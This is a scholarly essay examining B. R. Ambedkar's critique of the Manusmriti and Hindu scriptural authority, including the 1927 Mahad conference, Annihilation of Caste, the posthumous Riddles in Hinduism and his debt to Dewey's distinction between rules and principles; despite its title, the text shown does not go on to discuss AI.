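# Ambedkar's critique of Hindu scripture as a moral foundation, and what it means for drawing AI values from dharma

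## Ambedkar, the Hindu law books and the works in which he criticised them

Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar (1891–1956) was an Indian jurist, economist and political leader who came from an Untouchable caste and chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. From the 1920s until his death he argued that the Hindu scriptures, above all a Sanskrit law book called the Manusmriti, make inequality a sacred duty and cannot be the foundation of a morality. Indians still disagree about this argument, which also bears on a newer proposal to draw values for artificial intelligence from dharma, the central ethical idea of those scriptures.

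Most of Ambedkar's critique is in three works. Of these, he published only *The Annihilation of Caste* (1936) himself. *Riddles in Hinduism* and "Philosophy of Hinduism" appeared about thirty years after his death, from typescripts and drafts among his papers.

### Dharma, the law books and caste

The word dharma comes from a Sanskrit root that means to hold or support. English translators have tried duty, law, right conduct, religion and religious ordinance, and Sanskrit writers used the word in all of these senses. Much of the disagreement over Ambedkar depends on which sense is meant. Hindu tradition also distinguishes sadharana dharma, the duties that fall on everyone, such as truthfulness and non-injury, from vishesha dharma, the duties that depend on a person's birth rank, stage of life, sex or circumstances. The rule that only a Brahmin may teach the Veda is an example of vishesha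 dharma.

Hindus traditionally divide their authoritative texts into shruti and smriti. Shruti ("what is heard") is revelation, meaning the Vedas. Smriti ("what is remembered") is the tradition handed down by human sages, and includes the epics, the Puranas (collections of myth and legend) and the law books. In theory the Veda prevails wherever the two conflict. Dharmashastra is the part of smriti concerned with rules of conduct, ritual and law, together with later scholars' commentaries on it. Its oldest texts are terse prose manuals attributed to figures such as Apastamba and Vasishtha. Verse codes attributed to Manu and Yajnavalkya came later. Ambedkar often ignores these distinctions and uses "the Shastras" to mean whatever scriptures sanction caste.

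The Manusmriti, or Laws of Manu, is the best known of the verse codes. Tradition ascribes it to Manu, the mythical first man. Most scholars date it between the second century BCE and the third century CE, and Patrick Olivelle, who prepared the 2005 critical edition, argued for the second or third century CE. Its roughly 2,700 verses, in twelve chapters, begin with the creation of the world and end with rebirth and liberation. In between, they cover the education of a student, marriage, food and purity, the life of the hermit and the renouncer, the duties of a king, court procedure, debt, theft, assault, adultery, inheritance, the supposed origin of mixed castes, and penances. Many of the rules vary with the rank of the people involved, so the penalty for the same insult or assault depends on who commits it against whom. How far Indians ever lived by these rules is disputed.

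That rank is varna, the fourfold ordering of Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders and farmers) and Shudras (servants of the other three). Everyday caste is divided much more finely, into thousands of jatis, the usual Indian word for castes. A jati is a hereditary group whose members marry among themselves, a practice sociologists call endogamy. Each jati claims a place in the varna order, and its neighbours often contest the claim. The people whom caste Hindus treated as polluting to touch ranked beneath all four varnas. Caste Hindus barred them from wells, temples and schools and left them work such as hauling away dead cattle. English speakers in Ambedkar's day commonly called them "Untouchables", and British officials wrote "Depressed Classes". The usual name now is "Dalits", from a word for broken or crushed.

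### From Mahad to the break with Hinduism

Ambedkar belonged to the Mahars, an Untouchable caste of western India that had long served in the British army, and his father had taught in an army school. In 1913 a scholarship from the ruler of Baroda took him to Columbia University in New York, where he studied economics and attended lectures by the philosopher John Dewey. He continued his studies at the London School of Economics and qualified as a barrister. When he returned to India, people still regarded his touch as defiling, though he was better educated than almost all of them.

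Ambedkar's first large public confrontation with scripture grew out of a dispute over drinking water. In 1923 the Bombay Legislative Council resolved that Untouchables should have access to public tanks and schools. The town of Mahad, south of Bombay, then declared its Chawdar Tank open to them, but none dared use it. In March 1927 about ten thousand people gathered at Mahad for a conference of the Depressed Classes, and Ambedkar led them to the tank and drank. Two hours later, after a rumour spread that they meant to enter a temple, a crowd with bamboo sticks attacked delegates in the conference tent and in the streets, seriously wounding about twenty. Volume 17 of *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar Writings and Speeches*, the collected edition that the government of Maharashtra began in 1979, recounts these events through newspaper reports and passages from Dhananjay Keer's biography.

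The second Mahad conference opened on 25 December 1927. In his address Ambedkar pointed out that the Untouchables' cattle could go to the tank while their owners could not, and that Muslims and other non-Hindus used it freely. He concluded that the caste Hindus excluded Untouchables because they feared equality, not to protect the water. He said that abolishing untouchability alone was too low an aim, because an Untouchable freed of the stigma would at best become a Shudra, and the smritis offered nothing to Shudras. G. N. Sahasrabuddhe, a Brahmin colleague of Ambedkar's, then read aloud the Manusmriti's passages on the treatment of Shudras. The meeting resolved to burn the book, and did so that day.

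The delegates at Mahad did not disown Hinduism. They intended their declaration of rights as a basis for rebuilding Hindu society, in which all Hindus would belong to one varna, the law would forbid labels such as Brahmin and Kshatriya, and priests would have to pass a competitive examination. Caste Hindus had obtained a temporary injunction over the tank, and although 3,884 volunteers signed up to defy it, Ambedkar persuaded them to wait for the court's decision.

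The burning lost him sympathy even among journals that supported the removal of untouchability. He defended it in his Marathi paper, *Bahishkrit Bharat*, arguing that the Manusmriti sanctified the oppression of Untouchables and was a main source of the Hindu law then in force. Eleven years later he told an interviewer that his followers had burned the book as "a symbol of injustice". The explanations differ slightly, since the first treats the Manusmriti as a working source of law and the second treats it as an emblem. Critics who say that few Hindus ever read the book have a stronger reply to the first.

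By 1935 he had given up on reforming Hinduism from within. At Yeola, in the Bombay Presidency, he announced that he had been born a Hindu, which he could not help, but would not die one. He did not convert for another 21 years, during which he became independent India's first law minister and chaired the drafting committee of its Constituent Assembly. The constitution of 1950 abolishes untouchability and forbids its practice. He left the cabinet in September 1951 over the stalled Hindu Code Bill, which would have rewritten Hindu law on marriage and inheritance. On 14 October 1956, at Nagpur, he and several hundred thousand followers converted to Navayana, his own reworking of Buddhism. He died on 6 December that year.

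### Annihilation of Caste

The one book in which Ambedkar had full control of the text began with an invitation from the Jat-Pat-Todak Mandal (roughly, the "caste-breaking society"), a group of caste-Hindu reformers in the Punjab. The society asked him to preside over its annual conference at Lahore in the spring of 1936. He was reluctant because he didn't enjoy such company, but the society persisted. Its secretary, Sant Ram, especially wanted him to explain a formula from one of his letters, that nobody could break caste without annihilating the religious notions it rests on.

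Ambedkar printed the correspondence as a prologue to the book, so this account comes mostly from him, though the society's own letters support it on the main points. They first disagreed over whether to print the address in Bombay, as he wanted, or in Lahore, as the society wanted, and he came to suspect that the society only wanted to see the text early. In April its emissary, Har Bhagwan, read part of the draft in Bombay and wrote afterwards that some friends would prefer Ambedkar to leave out at least the word "Veda" for the time being. Ambedkar ordered a thousand copies. Eight days after his first letter, Har Bhagwan sent another with much larger demands. He called the closing part irrelevant and objected that it attacked the morality and reasonableness of the Vedas, spoke of annihilating Hindu religion and hinted that Ambedkar was about to leave it. Unless Ambedkar cut these passages,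 the society would postpone the conference indefinitely.

In his reply of 27 April 1936, Ambedkar refused to change the speech, reminding the society that he had said he would not alter a comma. He wrote that as a lawyer he knew the rules of relevance, and that a speech on caste could hardly leave out how to destroy it. In his view, the reformers' favoured remedies, dinners and marriages between castes, did not address the cause of caste. The society cancelled the conference, and Ambedkar put the printed copies of the speech on sale.

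The book addresses caste Hindus who already oppose caste, so much of it shows them what their own position implies. It is long partly because the society had sent Ambedkar a list of questions that its opponents often raised and asked him to answer them in the speech. Further editions appeared in 1937 and 1944, and the text now circulates with M. K. Gandhi's rejoinder, "A Vindication of Caste", and Ambedkar's answer to it.

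### Riddles in Hinduism

Nearly all that is known about the writing of *Riddles in Hinduism* comes from Nanak Chand Rattu, a government typist who worked for Ambedkar in the evenings from 1951 to 1956 and published two memoirs in the 1990s. Rattu says Ambedkar started the book in January 1954 and finished it in November 1955. Ambedkar had four press copies typed because he expected to have to use a Hindu printer and feared that the manuscript might be lost or burnt. The preface to a later annotated selection, excerpted in Outlook India, follows Rattu on why Ambedkar did not publish it. He wanted to include two photographs, one of President Rajendra Prasad washing the feet of Brahmins at Benares and one of Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru at a Brahmin ceremony on Independence Day, but had found only the first. He was also short of money and gave priority to *The Buddha and His Dhamma*. He asked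 Nehru's government to buy 500 copies of that book, but it declined.

Ambedkar left no will. In January 1967 the new owner of the house where he had lived had Ambedkar's papers thrown into an open yard, and it rained that night. The surviving boxes passed into official custody and stayed there until a Nagpur lawyer, J. B. Bansod, sued to have the writings published. In 1976 the state of Maharashtra set up a committee to publish them.

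None of the four press copies has turned up. Scott Stroud (2020) writes in *Pragmatist Riddles in Ambedkar's Riddles in Hinduism* that the editors "cobbled together" the published text from separate chapter manuscripts. It has 24 riddles in three parts (religious, social and political) and eight appendices. Some of the text is provisional. According to the notes in volume 4 of the collected edition, for example, the introduction is a seven-page manuscript with Ambedkar's handwritten corrections, and the editors added the words "have been made sacred and infallible" to complete the grammar of its harshest sentence, which is about the Vedas.

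*Riddles in Hinduism* came out in 1987, although the current reprint of volume 4, which contains it, dates the first edition to 14 April 1979. That is the date the series began. The reprints of volumes 3 and 17 carry the same line, and Subodh Minto, writing for the Ambedkarite site Round Table India, gives 14 April 1979 for the first volume and 2 October 1987 for the *Riddles*. A library catalogue entry for volume 4 and the annotated selection also give 1987. The strongest evidence is the protests, which began within weeks of October 1987, while there is no trace of any in 1979.

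An appendix, "The Riddle of Rama and Krishna", set off the protests. In it Ambedkar goes through the conduct of the two deities in the epics and finds it disgraceful. A column in the Marathi daily *Loksatta* drew attention to the appendix on 30 October. The Shiv Sena, a Hindu nationalist party, demanded its removal, and Velivada's *5th February (1988) in Dalit History* dates the party's big Bombay demonstration to 15 January 1988. Opponents burned copies of the book, and the state government withdrew the chapter. On 5 February Dalit organisations responded with a larger march. A participant whom Minto interviewed remembered a million people, while a newspaper headline the next day gave half a million. The government restored the chapter with a note that it "does not concur with the views expressed in this Chapter", which is still in the 2020 reprint.

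According to the editors, the book's most notorious chapter does not appear in Ambedkar's own table of contents. They found it as a 49-page typescript filed with another work, so they made it an appendix. Whether he meant to include it is therefore less certain than for any other part of the book.

### "Philosophy of Hinduism" and the weight of the drafts

The third work, the essay "Philosophy of Hinduism", survives as a bound typescript of 169 foolscap pages. The editors of volume 3 considered it complete in itself, though probably one chapter of a larger scheme. It was also published in 1987. The typescript is undated, but it cites A. E. Taylor's *The Faith of a Moralist* (1930), so Ambedkar wrote it in 1930 or later. It is the most systematic of the three works. Ambedkar says he will put Hinduism "on its trial" as a way of life by setting out its teaching and then judging it. His main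 evidence is the Manusmriti, which he calls the Bible of the Hindus. According to the summary in the People's Archive of Rural India's *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar (Vol. 3)*, he concludes that Hinduism fails the tests of social utility and individual justice.

Ambedkar's central claim does not depend on the posthumous drafts, which may not record his final views. At Mahad in 1927 he told the crowd that they refused to be bound by the Shastras and smritis and would "base our claims on justice and humanity". The 1936 book argues the same position at length, and he lost the chance to deliver it as a speech because he would not soften it. The posthumous works add detailed readings of particular texts and, in "Philosophy of Hinduism", a method for judging a religion. If Rattu remembers correctly, Ambedkar meant to publish the *Riddles*, so we can be fairly confident that its general position is his,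 but less confident about its wording. The only evidence that he meant to publish "Philosophy of Hinduism" is that somebody typed and bound it with care.

The drafts are also in tension on one point. In "Philosophy of Hinduism" Ambedkar holds that Hinduism has, in effect, a written constitution, which anyone can find in the Manusmriti. In the first of the *Riddles* he holds that Hinduism has no definite creed, and that a Hindu asked why he is one would be bewildered, since Hindus differ over which gods to worship and which scriptures to accept. He may have seen no conflict, if he thought that the social code was fixed but the beliefs were not. But he never published either text, and no surviving revision reconciles them. A defender of Hinduism can quote the first riddle against the essay, because it is much harder to condemn a religion on the evidence of one law book if its followers do not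 agree on which scriptures bind them.

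## How the scriptures claim authority, and why Ambedkar rejects the claim

Many reformers hoped to persuade caste Hindus that caste was irrational. In part 22 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar argues that these reformers had not asked whether a Hindu who accepts the scriptures is free to follow his reason. He answers as a lawyer would, by turning to the verses of the Manusmriti that fix which texts count as authority and what to do when they conflict.

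### The sources of dharma

Ambedkar starts from Manu 2.12, which lists the ways of knowing dharma. He counts three: the Veda, smriti and sadachara, or customary conduct. A Hindu must follow one of these and, he says, "cannot follow anything else". Verse 2.11 requires virtuous people to cast out any twice-born man (a member of the upper three varnas) who relies on the science of argument and treats Veda and smriti with contempt, because he is an atheist and a scorner of the Veda. Ambedkar reads this as a complete ban on using reason to interpret scripture.

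He then goes through the rules for conflicts between texts. If two Vedic texts disagree, both are dharma and a Hindu may follow either (2.14). The Veda takes precedence over a smriti, and Manu's smriti over other smritis, according to Brihaspati, another lawgiver. After each rule Ambedkar adds that nobody may ask which text accords with reason. He also quotes a Mahabharata verse under which the Puranas, Manu's law, the Vedas and medicine may not be challenged by argument. Since the Vedas and smritis deal with varna and caste, he concludes that appeals to reason against caste can have no effect on a Hindu.

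The evidence for this is uneven. Bibek Debroy, who translated the verses for an annotated edition of Ambedkar's book, could not find the Mahabharata verse in the critical edition of the epic, only a variant among the passages its editors rejected. The remark about not asking which text accords with reason is Ambedkar's own and appears in none of the three conflict rules. The rule for two Vedic texts lets the Hindu choose between them and doesn't limit his grounds for choosing. So the ban on reason rests mostly on 2.11, where the offence is contempt for the sources, which is narrower than using reason to interpret them.

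### Custom and the example of good men

Instead of relying on argument, a reformer might urge Hindus to follow saints such as Ramanuja and Kabir, who worked against caste, since sadachara literally means good conduct. Ambedkar replies that in the law books sadachara means ancient custom, good or bad. One of the two verses he cites says that whatever people do in a region, whether in accordance with dharma or against it, is its established usage. Debroy could not trace that verse, and the word it defines is charitra, not sadachara.

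The other verse is a variant of Manu 2.18 and is better supported. Manu defines the conduct of virtuous men as the custom handed down among the varnas and mixed castes of one country, which the preceding verse identifies as Brahmavarta, a tract between two sacred rivers in the north. Ambedkar's version extends the rule to every country. In both versions, a custom qualifies because people inherited it, and nobody has to show that it is good.

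In the *Riddles*, Ambedkar quotes some older law books that are less helpful to his case. They rest authority on the practice of the shishtas, the cultivated or learned. Vasishtha defines a shishta as someone whose heart is free from desire. Baudhayana requires freedom from envy, pride, greed and hypocrisy, as well as training in the Veda. A reformer could use these definitions because they make the character of the people who follow a custom matter. But Baudhayana's requirement of Vedic learning would have excluded Kabir, who was a weaver.

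Ambedkar's last example here is a short injunction not to follow the conduct of the gods. He says it forbids Hindus from copying even the gods' good deeds, though the phrase does not mention good deeds. He later criticised the behaviour of Rama and Krishna, so he might have been expected to approve of the rule.

### Penance and the train journey

Ambedkar next points out that thousands of Hindus broke caste rules on railway journeys and trips abroad, where they could not keep their usual distance from other castes, and went back to observing them afterwards. He thinks this ought to have destroyed their belief in caste. He says people live mostly by habit and reflect only when a dilemma forces them to. A train journey creates such a dilemma, because a man who cannot always observe caste has reason to ask why he observes it at all. Ambedkar takes his definition of reflective thought almost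 word for word from *How We Think*, by his old teacher Dewey.

According to Ambedkar, the man does not ask because of prayaschitta, or penance. The scriptures tell a Hindu to keep caste as far as he can and to perform a penance when he can't, such as a fast, a ritual bath or gifts to Brahmins. Because each breach has a remedy, it no longer counts as evidence against the rule. Ambedkar says this spirit of compromise has given caste "a perpetual lease on life".

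This is the most original step in part 22, and it does not depend on a doubtful verse. But it is a claim about psychology, and Ambedkar offers no evidence that train passengers performed penances, or that they would have questioned caste without them. A rule he copied out for the *Riddles* also complicates the claim, because it bars a twice-born man who habitually travels by sea from ordinary company even after penance. So for foreign travel, Ambedkar's other example, some authorities did not let penance fully restore a man's standing.

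In practice people reopened it. Gandhi's caste expelled him for sailing to England in 1888. When he returned, his brother took him to bathe in the sacred river at Nasik and gave a caste dinner. One faction readmitted him, while another refused. His case fits Ambedkar's account better than it fits the rule.

### How the Vedas became infallible

Part 22 assumes that Hindus treat the Veda as beyond question. In *Riddles in Hinduism*, Ambedkar asks how they came to do so. The orthodox theory is that the Vedas are apaurusheya, "not of human making", and therefore free of human error.

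Riddle 4 sets this theory beside the dharmasutras, the oldest law books. Gautama names the Veda as the source of the law, along with the tradition and practice of those who know it. Vasishtha falls back on the practice of the shishtas when Veda and smriti give no rule. Baudhayana adds, as a further resort, an assembly of at least ten that includes an expert in each of the four Vedas, but he then allows five, three, or one blameless man. Apastamba begins with the agreement of those who know the law. From this Ambedkar infers that the agreed decision of the learned was originally the only law, and that the Veda became the sole authority in Gautama's time.

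Ambedkar's historical argument does not hold up. He says that Apastamba gives the Vedas no authority, but the next line of Apastamba, which he quotes, names them as one. Scholars usually date Gautama before Baudhayana and Vasishtha, while his argument depends on the reverse order. His draft also breaks off just before a quotation he meant as further support. The quotations do show that early jurists could consult several sources, and that some trusted a meeting of learned men to settle what the texts left open.

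Riddle 5 makes a stronger argument. Each Veda has its anukramanis, ancient indices, and the fullest index to the Rig-Veda names the rishi, or sage, who composed each hymn. The poets also speak as authors. They offer Indra a "new hymn", distinguish earlier sages from modern ones, and in one case say they have fashioned a hymn "as men make works". The traditional reply is that the rishis saw the hymns rather than composed them. This explains the indices well enough, since the names could be those of seers, but it is harder to reconcile with a poet who says he has made something new.

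Ambedkar also shows that the orthodox philosophers disagreed about why the Veda has authority:

- The Nyaya school, which specialised in logic, trusted the Veda because a competent author had uttered it, as one trusts a sound medical treatise.
- The Vaisheshika school traced it to God.
- The Sankhya school denied both that the Veda was eternal and that any god had deliberately composed it, and held that its truth was self-evident.
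- The Mimamsa school, which specialised in interpreting Vedic ritual, held that it had no author of any kind.

The argument Ambedkar most wants to expose comes from Jaimini, the founder of Mimamsa, who holds that God could not have spoken the Veda. God has no body, Jaimini argues, and so no palate to pronounce the words with. If God took on a body, he would have bodily senses and could not perceive the things beyond the senses that the Veda reveals. Jaimini also argues that sound is eternal and a speaker only makes it audible. He concludes that words and their connection with their meanings are eternal, and so is the Veda. Ambedkar calls these premises absurd and asks whether the purpose was to protect a text that made Brahmins the lords of everyone else.

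Ambedkar does not consider the reasoning behind the doctrine that the Veda has no author. Any author might be mistaken or lying, so a text without one would be free of both risks. That is a serious attempt to solve a real problem, whatever one thinks of eternal sound, and a suspicious motive would not refute it. The disagreement among the schools weakens the case for infallibility more than the motive does, because it shows that Hindus could accept the Veda's authority without thinking it eternal or authorless. It also weakens part 22, since these philosophers argued in public about the foundations of scripture and remained orthodox.

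### Varnas with many origins

Hindus who hold that the social order is divine usually point to the Purusha Sukta, a hymn in the tenth book of the Rig-Veda. In Riddle 16 Ambedkar collects rival accounts of the order's origin, mostly from John Muir's nineteenth-century anthology of Sanskrit texts, some of which are below.

| Text | Where the varnas come from |
|---|---|
| Rig-Veda 10.90 (Purusha Sukta) | The gods sacrifice a cosmic man; the Brahmin is his mouth, the Kshatriya his arms, the Vaishya his thighs, and the Shudra springs from his feet |
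| Shatapatha Brahmana | The creator Prajapati produces Brahmins, Kshatriyas and Vaishyas by uttering three sacred words |
| Taittiriya Brahmana | Vaishyas come from the Rig-Veda, Kshatriyas from the Yajur-Veda, Brahmins from the Sama-Veda; elsewhere Brahmins come from the gods and Shudras from demons |
| Ramayana | A woman called Manu, wife of the sage Kashyapa, gives birth to all four |
| Mahabharata (one of several accounts) | The sage Bhrigu gives each varna a colour, then concedes that there is no difference between castes, and defines each varna by conduct |
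| Harivamsha | Vishnu forms Brahmins from an imperishable element and Shudras from a modification of smoke |

Ambedkar concludes that the Brahmins invented the Purusha Sukta's theory and slipped it into the Rig-Veda against established tradition. He overstates the conflict between the Vedas. He writes that none of the others agree with the Rig-Veda, although he has just noted that the Atharva-Veda includes the same hymn, and in a longer draft he says that the White Yajur-Veda does too. Most Sanskritists think the hymn is one of the latest in the Rig-Veda, but that doesn't show that the Brahmins planted it, and Ambedkar has no direct evidence that they did.

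The contradictions in the table would not much trouble a Mimamsa scholar. Mimamsa held that only the Veda's injunctions create duties, and treated stories of origin as praise or explanation attached to them. On that view, the rules about varna stand even if every creation story fails. The contradictions are a bigger problem for ordinary believers who keep caste because they think God made people that way. Ambedkar said they were his audience.

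### Practices suspended for the present age

Kali varjya means "things to be avoided in the Kali age", the last and worst of the four ages, in which Hindus believe they are living. Under this doctrine, certain practices that were valid in earlier ages are now forbidden. Riddle 20 lists 43 of them from the Aditya Purana. Ambedkar took the list from a paper by P. V. Kane, the leading historian of dharmashastra. It includes fathering a son with a dead brother's widow, the remarriage of widows, killing a cow in sacrifice, and intermarriage among the three upper varnas.

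Ambedkar is puzzled that the list forbids these things without condemning them. Earlier authorities did both. Apastamba, for instance, forbade giving all the property to the eldest son and also said it was wrong. The riddle ends by asking why the Brahmins invented a way of banning a practice without calling it a sin.

The most likely answer follows from Riddles 4 and 5. If the Veda is infallible and prescribes a cow sacrifice, a jurist cannot say that the sacrifice was wrong, only that its time has passed. Kali varjya let the law change without admitting any error in the text. The changes went in different directions, but several made caste stricter. Besides the ban on marriage between varnas, Brahmins could no longer accept food from a Shudra even after going three days without eating, accept cooked food from the Shudras who worked for them, or employ Shudras as cooks.

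### How much room is left for reason

A larger objection is that Manu left more room for conscience and argument than Ambedkar allows. The half-verse Ambedkar quotes for his three sanctions also names a fourth, what is agreeable to oneself, and the line he leaves out calls the list "fourfold". The verse he cites therefore contradicts his flat statement that a Hindu can follow nothing beyond the three. A reformer may gain little from this, though, because the fourth source comes last and the commentator Kulluka confined it to cases where the law already allows a choice.

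Manu also explicitly recommends reasoning. In verse 12.105, as translated in Jha (1920), *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi*, he says that anyone who wants a pure knowledge of dharma must understand perception, inference and scripture. In 12.106, he adds that only the man who explores the teaching by reasoning understands dharma. Jha's English omits a qualification in the Sanskrit he prints, that the reasoning must not conflict with the Veda and the shastra. Ambedkar knew this verse, since he warns in a footnote in the *Riddles* drafts that 2.11 "must be read in conjunction with" it, but *Annihilation of Caste* does not mention it.

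The commentary of Medhatithi, an early and influential reader of Manu, illustrates what this reasoning was for. His example is a rite for the sun modelled on another rite whose formula names the fire god, Agni (Sanskrit text in Olivelle 2021, *Manusmriti with Manubhashya*). A man who reasons sees that "Agni" does not belong in the rite for the sun and removes the word. A medieval Vedanta commentator quoted the same verse to show that, on matters beyond the senses, reasoning may only support scripture. Such reasoning takes skill, but it does not help someone who wants to ask whether a Vedic rule is just.

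Ambedkar credits the Mimamsa and Nyaya philosophers with setting out their opponents' case before answering it. The Mimamsa scholar Jaimini, for example, records the complaint that the Veda contains nonsense about an old ox in a blanket and slippers. Shabara, his earliest surviving commentator, rejected a smriti rule about wrapping a sacrificial post in cloth partly because he suspected that greedy priests had wanted the cloth. Shabara was an orthodox scholar using Ambedkar's own method of asking who profits, but he had no thought of applying it to the Veda.

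The best verse for Ambedkar's opponents is Manu 4.176, because it tells people to give up even a valid rule if others disapprove of it. In Jha's translation, a man should give up wealth and pleasure that conflict with righteousness, and "also righteousness if it be conducive to unhappiness, or disapproved by the people". Later jurists set aside rules on this ground. Vijnaneshvara, who wrote an influential commentary on Yajnavalkya around 1100, used a similar verse to reject the eldest son's larger share of an inheritance, though he admitted that scripture allowed it.

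This shows that the tradition could discard a rule. But the test in 4.176 is public disapproval, which protects whoever the public already sides with. At Mahad in 1927, the public disapproved of the people who drank from the tank. A Hindu in India today, where the constitution has abolished untouchability, could use the verse against caste with much better prospects, but only after the public had changed its mind.

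Ambedkar's argument survives in a weaker form. Manu and his commentators allowed reasoning about what scripture requires, and sometimes let people abandon what it permits, but they did not let reason overrule the Veda on the grounds that it was unjust. So a reformer who tells an orthodox believer that caste is unjust is giving a reason that, under these rules, cannot override a text. The verses do not show how many Hindus were orthodox believers of this kind.

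### A fixed code that kept changing

*Annihilation of Caste* and the *Riddles* can seem to describe two different religions. In part 23 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar attacks dharma as a body of commands and says the worst thing about the code is that its laws must be the same "yesterday, today, and forever". In the introduction to the *Riddles*, he says the Brahmins have "changed and chopped", abandoning the Vedic gods when worshipping them was no longer profitable, and that Hindu society has at times changed radically.

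These claims are compatible if the first concerns the code's standing and the second its history. In 1936 Ambedkar complains that the code "has been invested with the character of finality and fixity", a status that people gave it and can take away. In the *Riddles* he then tries to show that the finality was never real. Kawade (2021), in *Clearing of the Ground*, describes this as the purpose of Ambedkar's way of reading. Ambedkar puts dates and changes back into a tradition its followers call sanatan, or eternal, because people who think their social order has never changed will conclude that it never can. In another manuscript he writes that ancient Indian history must be "exhumed" from the mythology covering it.

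Ambedkar reads the scriptures differently depending on his purpose. To explain what holds caste in place, he considers only how ordinary Hindus have understood the Shastras, and in part 20 he dismisses any appeal to a more correct reading as a quibble. To show that the scriptures don't deserve believers' trust, he compares them line by line and asks who gained from each change. A critic could fairly complain that he uses whichever reading, popular or scholarly, is more damaging. But it is still legitimate to show believers that a text they trust as eternal has changed over time.

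Ambedkar acknowledged the limits of such work in *The Untouchables* (1948). In a passage Kawade quotes, he compares himself to a palaeontologist imagining an extinct animal from scattered bones and teeth, and calls the result "a work of art even more than of history". The same caution applies to the *Riddles*, where he proves that the texts disagree and that practice changed, but mostly guesses at why.

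The history Ambedkar recovers also supports an argument against him. If Brahmins could give up cow sacrifice without disowning the Veda, Hindus could presumably give up caste the same way, and reform would be more feasible than part 22 suggests. Ambedkar's own evidence contains an answer, though he never puts it together. Learned men decided what the Kali age forbade, and under Manu's rule (12.108) learned Brahmins also decide wherever the law gives no rule. They used that power to end sacrifices and to stop Brahmins eating food cooked by Shudras. The lowest castes had no part in these decisions, and each change left the claim of an eternal Veda intact for the next generation. That is why he told reformers to attack the claim itself, although he conceded in the same speech that the Upanishads might contain principles worth keeping, a point he took up again in Riddle 22.

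## A religion of rules and a religion of principles

At the end of part 22 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar tells the reformers to destroy the religion of the shrutis and smritis. He expected this to alarm them, and in part 23 he explains that he wants Hindus to exchange a religion of rules for a religion of principles, not to live without religion.

### The two definitions

Ambedkar writes that rules are practical. They are habitual ways of doing things according to prescription, and like cooking recipes they tell a person what to do and how to do it. Principles are intellectual, "useful methods of judging things". A principle such as justice prescribes no specific act, but it gives a person a heading under which to consider his desires and purposes, and reminds him what he should take into account. For example, "Do not eat food cooked by a Shudra" is a rule, while "Treat people justly"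 is a principle, and anyone who accepts the principle still has to work out what it requires of him at meals.

Ambedkar thinks acting on a principle instead of a rule changes the quality of the act. Suppose two men each give a beggar a meal, one because a ritual requires him to feed somebody that day, the other because he thinks he owes something to a hungry person. The beggar eats equally well either way, but the first man has only followed an instruction, while the second has made a judgement and can answer for it. Ambedkar would say the same even if the second man had judged badly and the beggar had needed a doctor more than a meal. He says an act done from a principle is "conscious and responsible" even if the principle is wrong, while an act done from a rule is mechanical even if the rule is right.

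### The argument step by step

From this distinction Ambedkar argues that most of what Hindus call religion is really something else:

1. A religious act need not be correct, but it must be a responsible one.
2. Acting on a rule is mechanical and destroys responsibility.
3. Religion must therefore consist mainly of principles.
4. The Vedas and smritis consist of commands and prohibitions. If they contain any universal principles, those principles do not govern a Hindu's life.
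5. What Hindus call religion is therefore really law, "or at best legalized class-ethics".
6. People accept that law can change, but they do not associate religion with change.
7. Hindus who come to see the code as law will therefore be ready to amend or abolish it.

For the fourth step, Ambedkar cites the Mimamsa scholar Jaimini, who defined dharma, in the translation Ambedkar uses, as "a desirable goal or result that is indicated by injunctive (Vedic) passages". Ambedkar relies on the second half, which ties dharma to commands, but the word "desirable" also limits what counts as dharma. The Veda describes a rite for killing an enemy, the hawk sacrifice, and the commentator Shabara denied that it was dharma because its result is harmful. So even the school most devoted to Vedic commands did not treat every Vedic instruction as dharma. But Shabara's reason for calling the killing harmful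 is that it is an injury and injury is forbidden, so his argument still relies on a command.

Jaimini was also answering a narrower question than Ambedkar's, which was how people can know dharma when they cannot see it. The founding text of the Vaisheshika school defines dharma by its results, as the source of prosperity and of the highest good, and only then brings in the Veda. Ambedkar is right that "commands and prohibitions" is an old and influential Hindu account of dharma, but it is not the only one.

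### What he took from Dewey and what he changed

Part 23 gives no source for the distinction between rules and principles. Stroud, in *Ambedkar's pragmatism drew heavily on the 1908 'Ethics'*, traces it to a textbook by John Dewey and James Hayden Tufts. Dewey wrote the theoretical part, where the distinction appears. Ambedkar's copy survives in a Bombay college, with pencil marks on 110 pages, including two lines beside the sentences that define rules and principles. The title page bears the name of K. A. Keluskar, a Bombay teacher who had lent Ambedkar books when he was a boy. Nobody knows when Ambedkar acquired the copy. Stroud guesses that he got it in the late 1920s or early 1930s, when he was already leading campaigns over water and temples, because he shows no clear sign of having read it before the 1930s.

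Much of the passage is Dewey's almost word for word, including the cooking recipes, so the changes are revealing. Dewey's examples of principles are chastity, justice and the golden rule, and Ambedkar keeps only justice. Dewey calls rules "habitual ways of doing things", and Ambedkar adds "according to prescription". The most important change is in how Ambedkar ranks the evils of fixed rules. For Dewey, "probably the worst evil" of a morality of fixed rules is that it reduces conscientious people to anxious and servile conformity. Ambedkar copies this description but calls it only the "first evil" of the Hindu code. For him the "worst" is that the code is fixed, which makes the injustice of having different laws for different classes permanent.

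Dewey was criticizing the Pharisees, the Puritans and the casuists, who tried to work out in advance the exact guilt of every kind of killing. His starting point was the Ten Commandments, which applied to everybody alike. The complaint that rules make people servile would count equally against a perfectly egalitarian code, so it cannot explain what is especially wrong with the Manusmriti. Ambedkar's added objection, that its laws differ by class, does explain this. He also argues that happiness varies with people's circumstances and the age they live in, so a code that never changes is bound to restrict them.

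Scholars disagree about how much of Dewey's philosophy Ambedkar adopted along with his wording. Mukherjee (2009), in *B. R. Ambedkar, John Dewey, and the Meaning of Democracy*, argues that Ambedkar remade Dewey's ideas for his own study of India, and she warns against reading his work of the 1930s without them. Stroud calls him a pragmatist, a member of Dewey's philosophical school, who adapted its ideas. Berg and Midtgarden (2020) reject the label. They point out that Dewey wanted reformers to take the desirable traits of existing communities and use them to criticise the undesirable ones. This method relied on his view that modern societies consist of overlapping groups with some shared interests. Ambedkar could not draw a democratic ideal from caste, because caste exists to keep groups apart.

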